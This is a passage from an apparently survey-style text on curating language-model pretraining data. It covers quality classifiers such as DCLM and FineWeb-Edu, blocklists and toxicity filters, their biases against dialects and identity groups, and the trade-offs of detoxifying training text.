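Newer extractors use language models. In *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to label each block of a page as main content or not. They then scored how closely the extracted code and formulas matched the originals, with 1 being a perfect match. Their tool scored 0.91 for code and 0.94 for formulas, while Trafilatura scored 0.13 and 0.61. These figures come from their own benchmark, which may favour their tool. On overall extraction quality, their tool beat Trafilatura by 0.82 to 0.64 on that benchmark, but by only 0.83 to 0.79 on WCXB.

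The better extraction improved training modestly. When both texts were filtered the same way, a model trained on the better-extracted text averaged 50.8% on 13 benchmarks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on Trafilatura's. Running a language model on every page of Common Crawl would cost too much, so Ma and colleagues group pages that share a site template, run the model on one page per group and turn its decisions into simple rules for the rest. They estimate that the model needs to process only 0.4% of the pages.

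## Selecting text with quality classifiers

Smooth marketing copy can pass the cleaning rules as easily as a good encyclopedia article. Many developers use a quality classifier to choose among the pages that pass, and this step often removes a large share of the text. The classifiers behind DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, each delete about 90% of the text that reaches them.

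### Training on a reference set

In the older method, the developer trains a classifier to distinguish a reference set of good texts from a sample of ordinary web text. The classifier then scores every page by how likely it is to belong to the reference set, and the developer keeps the top-scoring fraction.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The reference set combined books, Wikipedia and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up learned weights for the words in a page and converts the total into a probability. OpenAI drew a random cutoff for each page, so a few low-scoring pages got through. The filter still discarded about 98.7% of the data, according to *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021).

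The choice of reference set makes a large difference. For DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues tried four reference sets and three cutoffs, training a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. The average scores below cover the same 22 tasks and use the same scale as their comparison of text extractors.

| Reference set | Share of pages kept | Average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
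| The same | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| A mix similar to GPT-3's | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |

ELI5 is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and a language model wrote most of the instruction data. This set beat Wikipedia and books, the conventional examples of good writing, by at least 3.5 points. The MMLU column is less informative because random guessing would score 25%.

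In tests with smaller models, the same classifier raised the average score from 27.5 with no extra filter to 30.2. Keeping pages that a language model judged helpful raised it to 28.6, while keeping the pages that other sites link to most lowered it to 26.1. Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use in picking out good training text.

### Imitating a language model's grades

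A newer method replaces the reference set with grades from a large language model. Grading every page this way would cost too much, so the developer has the model grade a sample and then trains a small classifier to predict the grades.

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They told the model to add points one at a time, giving a page its first point for containing some basic information on an educational topic and its third for coherently introducing concepts from school curricula. They aimed the instructions at school level to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers.

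They then fitted a linear regression to predict a page's grade from its embedding, a list of numbers that a small language model computes to represent the text. Keeping the pages with a predicted grade of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Scoring all of FineWeb's pages took 6,000 hours on H100 processors.

The classifier reproduces the grades only roughly. On pages held back from training, it separated grades of 3 and above from lower ones with an F1 score of 0.82. It is much worse at predicting the exact grade. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes an Arabic model, reports an F1 score averaged over the grades of 0.50 for the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 0.48 for an Arabic version. The embedding model can process only 512 tokens at a time, so the classifier probably grades a long article by its opening.

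What the grader is asked to judge also matters. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that a language model graded inconsistently when asked about overall quality, because the term is vague. The team asked about educational value, science content and toxicity instead, and trained its own classifier because the FineWeb-Edu one was trained only on English.

### What the score measures

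For a classifier trained on a reference set, simple mathematics shows what the score means. Let p_ref(x) be the probability of text x under the reference set and p_web(x) its probability under the web. If the classifier sees equal numbers of examples from each and learns perfectly, Bayes' rule gives the probability that x came from the reference set:

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

Dividing the top and bottom by p_web(x), and writing r for the ratio p_ref(x) / p_web(x), gives

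s = r / (1 + r)

A text that is equally common in both sets has r = 1 and a score of 0.5. A text nine times as common in the reference set has a score of 0.9. Because s always rises with r, ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by r. Training on unequal numbers of examples from the two sets would change the scores but not the ranking.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) points out that, under this formula, a page can score well because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare on the web. The top-scoring pages therefore need not be typical of the reference set. As an invented example, suppose the reference set consists of answers to questions and all text falls into three kinds.

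| Kind of text | Share of reference set | Share of web | r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions to science problems | 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Everyday questions and answers | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Everything else | 30% | 69% | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Everyday questions and answers are the most common text in the reference set, but worked solutions score higher because the web has so few of them. A filter that keeps the top-scoring 1% of the web keeps only worked solutions and excludes the kinds of text that make up the other 90% of the reference set.

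A looser filter doesn't reproduce the reference set either. If k is the share of the web that the filter keeps and τ is the lowest ratio that passes, the probability of a text in the filtered corpus is

p_kept(x) = p_web(x) / k if r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

The texts that pass therefore keep the proportions they had on the web. With k at 10%, the filter in the example keeps all the worked solutions and fills the other nine percentage points with everyday questions and answers. The ratio of everyday questions and answers to worked solutions is then 9 to 1, compared with 6 to 1 in the reference set.

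The derivation doesn't apply to FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier predicts a grade and has no reference set.

### Better benchmark scores, worse prediction

Nait Saada and colleagues tested how this affects a model. They filtered a large web corpus with classifiers trained on different reference sets, keeping anywhere from all of the pages to a very small share, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the pages they kept. They always kept enough text to avoid repeating any during training. They then measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and how well it predicted the reference set.

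For four of the five reference sets, accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. For the fifth, a set of mathematical web pages, accuracy dropped at the strictest settings, probably because the selected text was too specialised. Stricter filtering at first made models better at predicting the reference set, then made them worse, except when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set. With OpenOrca (questions with answers written by language models) and KnowledgePile (web pages on specialised subjects), the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

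The error of an ideal model on the reference set would be

H(ref) + KL(ref ‖ kept)

Here H(ref) is the unpredictability of the reference text, which no filter can change. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the kept text is from the reference set, so a rising error suggests that stricter filtering moved the corpus away from the text it was supposed to resemble. The evidence is indirect because a small model is far from ideal.

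To find out where the error came from, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter got stricter, the models predicted the top-scoring part better, while their error on the bottom-scoring part rose sharply. So the filter in effect also favours the part of the reference set that is least like the web. That part seems more useful for benchmarks. Further training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, but training on the whole set didn't. Models trained on data selected by importance resampling, which tries to match the reference set's proportions and is covered in a later section, predicted OpenOrca better but did worse on ARC-Easy.

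Another experiment tested whether a developer with unlimited reference text should train on it directly. The team used the top 20% of the web, as ranked by a classifier trained on OpenOrca, as a new reference set. A model trained on this set scored 50.1%. They then trained a second classifier on the set, and a model trained on the top 1% selected by that classifier scored 53.8%. Much of the gain may be due to the stricter cutoff of 1% rather than 20%.

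They also proposed a test of whether a score measures quality in a more general sense. If one text collection is really cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean one should predict even the dirty one better than a model trained on the dirty one does. This mostly held when they dirtied text by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but it didn't hold for classifier scores, which suggests that these scores mainly reflect style and subject. They advise using classifiers to remove bad pages in bulk and giving up the search for a tiny "golden" subset.

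### When stricter filtering backfires

Five years earlier, Gao had found that this kind of filtering can be too strict. He copied the GPT-3 method, using a public version of its Reddit-linked pages as the reference set, and varied the share of documents discarded from 41% to 93%. Each setting produced 40 gigabytes of text, so a shortage of text can't explain the results. As the filter became stricter, the average accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell.

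Gao's explanation is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. A page's score reflects both real quality and superficial likeness to the reference set. A loose filter removes mostly junk, which lacks both. Almost all of the highest-scoring pages are readable, so a stricter filter increasingly selects for superficial likeness.

He checked this by measuring what share of the filtered text resembled books. That share stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. A filter that picked out good writing in general should have raised it, because junk pages look nothing like books. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier, and accuracy on tasks built from similar text fell soon afterwards.

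Li and colleagues got their best results from the strictest of their three cutoffs, so Gao's turning point doesn't apply to every filter. They used a different reference set and started from text that had already passed the cleaning rules. The best cutoff also depends on the training budget, as a later section explains.

### Whose writing gets a high score

A classifier trained on a reference set may favour people who write like the set's authors. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* using American high-school newspapers. Students write all of these for local readers, but the schools vary widely in wealth and location. The collection had 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, published between 2010 and 2019.

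OpenAI had not released its filter, so the team rebuilt it from the published description. They used equal amounts of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages as the reference set and Common Crawl for contrast. The rebuilt filter correctly identified the source of new text 91.7% of the time. They then used it to score the school articles from 0 to 1. Below, a point means 0.01 on that scale.

The subject of an article had a large effect on its score. In a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food and restaurants, and one about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added about 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted about 5. The regression estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

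To find out whose writing scores well, Gururangan and colleagues averaged the scores for each newspaper. They then matched 968 schools with census and education data and ran a second regression.

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points more of the county's population is rural | −0.7 points |
| 10 percentage points more of the area's adults have a college degree | +0.6 points |
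| Local home values are twice as high | +1.0 point |
| The school has twice as many students | +0.6 points |
| The school is public, not private | +1.5 points |

Each effect is small, but the factors behind them tend to occur together. Suppose one public school has 2,000 students and is in a fully urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $800,000. Another has 250 students and is in a fully rural county, in an area where 15% of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $100,000. Adding up the estimated effects puts the first school's newspaper about 14 points ahead.

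All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between newspapers, so a school's circumstances predict its score poorly. The regression also doesn't control for what the students wrote about. If students in wealthy cities write more about national politics, part of the gap comes from subject matter. Rural students would still have less text in the corpus, but a different remedy, such as balancing subjects, might then make sense. The study compares scores, so it doesn't measure how many articles from each group a given cutoff would delete.

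Some newspapers might score higher because they are better written, so Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with three other standards of quality.

The first was factual accuracy. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable, and found that the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

They also scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The classifier's scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored 67 points above those on the baseline question, while essays on travelling in a group scored 2 points below it.

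Finally, they scored books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. The winning poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels, and lower even than fan fiction.

These results fit the formula. Plays and poems are rare in a reference set of encyclopedia articles, news and mostly prose books, so their ratio is low however good they are. An invented news story uses much the same words as a true one, and the classifier has no other information. Gururangan and colleagues point out that prizes and exams have their own social biases, so a mismatch with them doesn't prove that the filter is wrong. They argue that every choice of reference set favours some people's language, and that developers should explain their choice.

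The study covers one older filter and one unusual kind of writing. *Data Caricatures* (2025), discussed in the section on audits, tests 16 newer filters on African American Language.

### What FineWeb-Edu gained and lost

Penedo and colleagues trained the same 1.71-billion-parameter model twice, once on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb and once on 350 billion from FineWeb-Edu. The educational filter raised the model's score on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a larger set of science questions that includes ARC-Easy, from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best open corpus on that test, needed about 300 billion.

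The filter also changed which kinds of text the model predicts well. Penedo and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text worse. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Text | Perplexity with FineWeb | Perplexity with FineWeb-Edu | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers on arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 | −28% |
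| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 | −22% |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | +25% |
| Wikipedia on sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 | +30% |
| White-aligned tweets | 98.5 | 192.4 | +95% |
| African American tweets | 246.9 | 575.1 | +133% |

Before the educational filter, the model's perplexity was already 2.5 times as high on African American tweets as on white-aligned ones, and afterwards it was 3 times as high. Perplexity nearly doubled on the white-aligned tweets too, so most of the damage probably comes from losing short, informal writing of every kind, with an additional loss for African American Language. This damage would not show up on MMLU or ARC, because their questions are in standard written English.

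The sports result fits the filter's shift toward teaching and history and away from entertainment and travel.

That change in subjects may be the main source of the benchmark gains. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. Filtering with the FineWeb-Edu classifier raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.2%. Copying the filtered corpus's mix of topics and formats, without using the classifier to choose pages, kept up to 84% of that gain. Most of the improvement came from having more science and academic writing, and rather little from finding the better pages on each subject. The same experiment with the DCLM classifier's mix recovered much less of the gain, so that classifier must be selecting for something finer than topic and format.

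The filter also lowered some scores. In the same tests, the score on ARC's harder questions rose from 34.0% to 42.3%, but HellaSwag, the test of sensible continuations, fell from 57.5% to 56.0%, and PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense, fell from 71.3% to 69.9%. When Wettig and colleagues combined the classifier with a mix of topics and formats tuned for both MMLU and HellaSwag, HellaSwag rose to 62.5% and MMLU hardly changed. So the losses come from the imbalance between subjects, which a developer can correct.

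Quality filters can favor different subjects in different languages. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, built a Romanian version of the classifier. Text about food and dining made up a similar share of the unfiltered Romanian and English corpora, but the Romanian filter increased that share while the English one reduced it. Benchmark scores improved in both languages, so this difference was not visible in the scores.

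Style also affects the grade. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and rose in all 26 subject areas they checked. Roughly 6% to 7% of the pages went from failing to passing.

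This is partly by design, since the grading instructions reward clear organisation and a coherent style. But it means the filter deletes some pages it would have kept if the same information had been worded differently. It also gives spammers an easy way to get text into a corpus.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz traced part of the problem to the original grader. On 100 pages, student volunteers following the same instructions gave grades that averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. But the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

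### How far classifiers disagree

Two good classifiers can choose mostly different pages, which suggests that they don't measure a single property called quality. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on one Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality, both chose only 10.1%. FineWeb-Edu alone chose 35.4%, and DCLM alone chose 54.4%.

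DCLM accepted about 22% of the documents that FineWeb-Edu accepted. DCLM accepts roughly a tenth of all text, so it would accept about a tenth of those documents even if the two filters were unrelated.

The two selections also differ in their sources. Of the 1,000 websites that supplied the most pages to each, 368 were on both lists. Britannica, dictionaries and NASA rank high for FineWeb-Edu, while LiveJournal, fan fiction and film reviews rank high for DCLM.

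Both selections nevertheless train good models. Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, with web text chosen by different classifiers. They built two new classifiers using FineWeb-Edu's method, with grades from Mistral and Nemotron models. They also combined these two with DCLM's classifier by giving each page the highest of its three rankings.

| Classifier | Share of tokens rated high quality | Average of ten tests |
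|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 59.0 |
| DCLM | 11% | 58.4 |
| Educational, Mistral's grades | 9% | 58.1 |
| Educational, Nemotron's grades | 14% | 58.0 |
| The last three combined | 25% | 59.4 |

The exact order means little, because DCLM's average is lowered by one test of social common sense, on which its model scored 33.9 and the combined selection's model scored 45.7. DCLM is slightly ahead on the other nine tests. The smaller selections probably also had to repeat more text to fill the training run. But the combined selection is about two to three times the size of the others and did roughly as well, so each classifier on its own must be rejecting a lot of text that is as useful as what it keeps.

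Even text with low grades has some value. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that one version of a small German model still improved when trained on pages that the developers' educational classifier had rejected.

Different selections also help with different tasks. *SmolLM2* (2025), the report on a family of small open models, compares models trained on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and ARC, and DCLM did better on HellaSwag and a test of common sense. A mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched the better corpus on most of these tests.

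Su and colleagues found that a standard set of cleaning rules deleted 18% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly. They trained two models, applying the rules to all the text for one and exempting highly rated pages for the other. The exemption raised the MMLU score from 54.1% to 57.5% but lowered the average of the other tests from 60.9% to 60.6%. For the final corpus, they applied the rules only to pages with low classifier scores.

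## Removing toxic, sexual and dangerous content

Quality classifiers remove little abuse or pornography, because well-written text can still be offensive. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compared the sources in a mixed corpus and found that books had some of the highest quality scores and also the most profane and sexual language. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) ran two quality classifiers modelled on GPT-3's over web text that names people, and both were more likely to keep sentences that toxicity filters had flagged than to keep the rest. The classifier trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of the flagged ones. The one trained on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones.

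Developers who want such text out of the corpus therefore add a content filter, usually a blocklist or a toxicity classifier. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe these filters only in general terms. As a result, most of the evidence comes from a few open filters.

### Word lists and address lists

The best-known word list is the one used to filter C4. It began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, and later studies call it the Shutterstock list. C4 leaves out any page that contains a word on the list, including "sex" and "porn", so it loses pages about sex education as well as pornography.

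A list that works for short search suggestions also does more damage on long pages. If each word on a page has a probability p of being on the list, a page of n words fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each word has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on the blocklist, a 400-word page has about a 4% chance of being removed, and a 5,000-word page has a 39% chance. These estimates are rough because offensive words cluster on certain pages, but the pages removed from C4 did tend to be longer. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. The list removed 7.6% of pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining pages about 430.

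The list also affected how Google's T5 model splits words. The model's English vocabulary came from the filtered corpus, where "sex" never appears, so T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex".

Other blocklists contain web addresses. *OSCAR*'s developers use one that schools use to control internet access, and it has about 3.7 million entries for adult content, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). An address list doesn't flag a hospital's page for discussing sexual health. But *OSCAR*'s list also covers some social networks where users can post adult material, so it can flag ordinary posts there.

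### Why toxicity classifiers react to identity terms

A toxicity classifier scores a whole text, so it could in principle distinguish an insult from a news report about one. The most widely used is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. It defines toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Its score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is.

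Toxicity classifiers are trained on online comments labelled by people, and words for minorities are unusually common in the toxic ones. Suppose 5% of the training comments are toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of the others. The odds that a comment is toxic start at 5 to 95. If it contains the word, they are multiplied by 3 / 0.5 = 6, which gives 30 to 95, or a probability of 24%. A classifier that relied on this word alone would give "My brother is gay" a score of 0.24, high enough for a strict filter to remove it. Using the surrounding words as well reduces the problem, but only if the training data has enough harmless comments that contain the word.

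Dialect causes similar errors. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies in which classifiers gave African American Language higher toxicity scores on average. The offensiveness of some words also depends on who uses them. Many Black speakers use a reclaimed form of a racial slur among themselves without giving offence, but a filter has no information about who wrote a page.

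### What C4's blocklist deleted

Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the pages that C4's blocklist had removed and sorted them into 50 clusters by their vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Some of the other clusters contained hate speech, and sorting by vocabulary can't show how many pages in a cluster were offensive.

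They also checked which identity terms were most strongly associated with removal. Their measure was pointwise mutual information, which in this case equals

log( P(removed | page mentions the term) / P(removed) )

A term's score is above zero if the filter removes pages containing it more often than pages in general. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored highest, well above words for race and ethnicity. The study doesn't give the removal rate for each term.

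In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were still the kind that the list's users wanted to delete. The percentages are rough because the sample is so small.

The largest differences were between dialects. Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to its most likely dialect of English, using a statistical model built from census data and 60 million tweets.

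| Variety of English | Share of pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American Language | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

The blocklist kept 58% of the AAL pages and 93.8% of the white-aligned ones. By the odds formula from the first section, it cut the ratio of AAL to white-aligned pages by 38%, leaving AAL at 0.07% of C4's documents. Some of that gap may come from how dialect was measured. The blocklist includes the reclaimed slur, which probably also makes the dialect model more likely to label a page as AAL. The model was also trained on tweets, so it may mislabel longer pages. But the gap is so wide that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web corpora.

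### Which people the filters flag

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on English sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. The sentences mentioned people whose gender or region of origin the team could identify. Two of the filters are lists: the Shutterstock list and Hatebase, which consists mainly of racist and misogynist slurs. The other two are classifiers: a fastText model from the Dolma corpus and HateBERT, a larger model trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse.

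| Filter | Transgender mentions flagged | Cisgender mentions flagged | Women's mentions flagged | Men's mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% |
| Hatebase list | 3.5% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 20.5% | 23.0% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The Shutterstock list flagged transgender mentions about 1.6 times as often as cisgender ones. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones because it contains no slurs aimed at transgender people, so it also misses abuse of them.

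Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only on sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they don't measure the share of all such mentions that a filter would remove. This can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a word list flags 40 out of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and other filters flag another 40 sentences about the first group but only 10 about the second. Among the flagged sentences, the word list's rate is 50% (40 of 80) for the first group and 80% (40 of 50) for the second, even though it flags 4% of all sentences about each group.

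The published numbers also don't quite fit that description of the set. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, each group's four rates would add up to at least 100%, but for men they add up to 76.9%. Some sentences must have entered the set in another way, perhaps because the team used a different threshold when selecting them.

The most extreme result was for sentences that mentioned people from Central America. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of them, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1%. The study reports only that each region it analysed had at least 50 sentences. Central America must have had at least 400, because Hatebase flagged 0.2% of its sentences, and a single flagged sentence in a smaller group would round to 0.3% or more. But hundreds of sentences can come from a handful of pages. A few pornographic sites that sort their videos by nationality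 could produce the 99.3% rate, and the study doesn't report how many pages or sites the sentences came from. Its confidence intervals treat every sentence as independent, so they don't account for sentences sharing a source. Until someone checks the sources, the figure is weak evidence about how filters treat Central Americans in general.

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a description of how doctors examine a wart, which the Dolma classifier had flagged. They agreed with each other on 85% of their decisions, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance. The 88.5% is probably too high for flagged text as a whole, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, and such borderline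 cases are more likely to be harmless than typical flagged text.

### How many mentions disappear

The benchmark by Stranisci and Hardmeier starts from unselected text, so it gives a better idea of the scale. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages from the same snapshot and matched the people named in them to entries in Wikidata, a public database. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions. They counted how many mentions each filter would remove, grouping people by gender and by whether they came from a Western or a post-colonial background.

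| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, another classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
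| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The five content filters nearly always removed more mentions of women than of men from the same background, but the effect on women's share of mentions was small. Women accounted for 20.6% of the mentions of Western people before filtering and 20.3% after filtering with the Shutterstock list. The quality classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages raised that share to 23.9%. In a pipeline with both kinds of filter, the quality classifier would probably raise women's share by more than the content filter lowered it.

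These numbers understate the effect of C4's rule, because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the sentence with the listed word, while C4 deletes the whole page. They also cover only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, and averages can hide large losses on particular subjects. Among Western women, the content filters removed pornographic actors most often, though that occupation wasn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Much of the gap may therefore come from deleting pornography, as the developers intended, but the filtered corpus still mentions fewer women. OpenAI corrected a similar skew in an image filter by reweighting, which a later section covers.

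The choice of filter affects which kinds of harmful text stay in the data. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. The words that matched most often on the Shutterstock list were sexual, while those on Hatebase included "slave" and "blacks".

### How much filtering reduces toxic output

Filtering makes models generate less toxic text. Welbl and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents with Perspective toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. They had each model continue each prompt 25 times and counted the prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

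| Training text | Documents kept | Toxic with no prompt | Toxic after a harmless prompt | Toxic after a toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| All of C4, with output checked | 100% | 1% | 5% | 31% |

Removing 15% of the documents cut the rate after a harmless prompt from 44% to 28%. C4 was already fairly clean because it had been filtered with a blocklist, so filtering a rawer corpus might help more.

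Human raters also saw the improvement, which Perspective's scores alone could have partly overstated because Perspective had also filtered the text. With the strictest filter, the average share of raters who called the models' continuations toxic fell from 11% to 2% for tweets in AAL and from 10% to 4% for white-aligned tweets. Each figure comes from 100 samples, so the difference between the dialects could easily be chance.

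Automatic toxicity scores become less reliable once a model produces little toxic text. Welbl and colleagues found that when heavily detoxified models produced continuations with the highest toxicity scores, people judged most of them harmless. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower the score would mostly be removing harmless text, including many mentions of gay people.

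In the method in the last row of the table, the unfiltered model wrote up to four continuations, and a second classifier picked the first acceptable one, or the least toxic if none passed. This reduced toxic output more than the strictest training filter did, without deleting any training text. Combining the two worked best, with rates of 1% after harmless prompts and 8% after toxic ones. But checking the output takes extra computation each time someone uses the model, and anyone who has the model's weights can switch the check off.

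### What the filtered model does worse

The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting text. The filtered model predicted C4 about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Perplexity rose by about 19% on the least toxic documents and to about 2.5 times its previous level on the most toxic ones.

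Prediction got worse for every group that Welbl and colleagues tested. It worsened more on tweets in African American Language than on white-aligned tweets, and more on Wikipedia sentences about actresses than on those about actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well. Among ethnic groups, it worsened most on text about Hispanic Americans. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same uneven pattern with other detoxification methods and traced it to biased toxicity labels.

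A small gap in average prediction error doesn't prove that a group is safe from harm. Welbl and colleagues showed this for the method of checking a model's output. Suppose the check accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model then gives each text at least ε times its original probability, so for a text of n tokens, the error per token rises by at most

−ln(ε) / n

If the check rejects 99% of texts about a group, ε is 0.01. For a text of 500 tokens, the error then rises by no more than 4.6 / 500, or about 0.009 per token. That increase would be easy to miss, even though the model would almost never produce text about that group. The proof doesn't cover filtering before training, but any audit that relies on perplexity alone could miss a similar loss.

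Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising toxic text, which matters to companies that use models to moderate comments. Longpre and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 with toxicity filters of different strengths. The stricter the filter, the less toxic text a model produced and the worse it was at identifying it. Removing the *least* toxic documents instead gave the best results on every toxicity-detection test.

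Scores on ordinary question answering also fell when much of the text was removed. The average rose 0.2% when 98% of the data was kept, but fell 1.2% when 86% was kept and 2.7% when 61% was kept. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have done worse because they had less text. Training a model after deleting the same amount at random would have settled this. But scores rose when they removed a similar amount of low-quality text, so having less text is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

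### Why some toxic text can make a model easier to clean up

Most people use models that have been through further training, so the toxicity of a freshly pre-trained model may not matter much. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on toxic text makes a model's toxicity easier to remove later. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the total.

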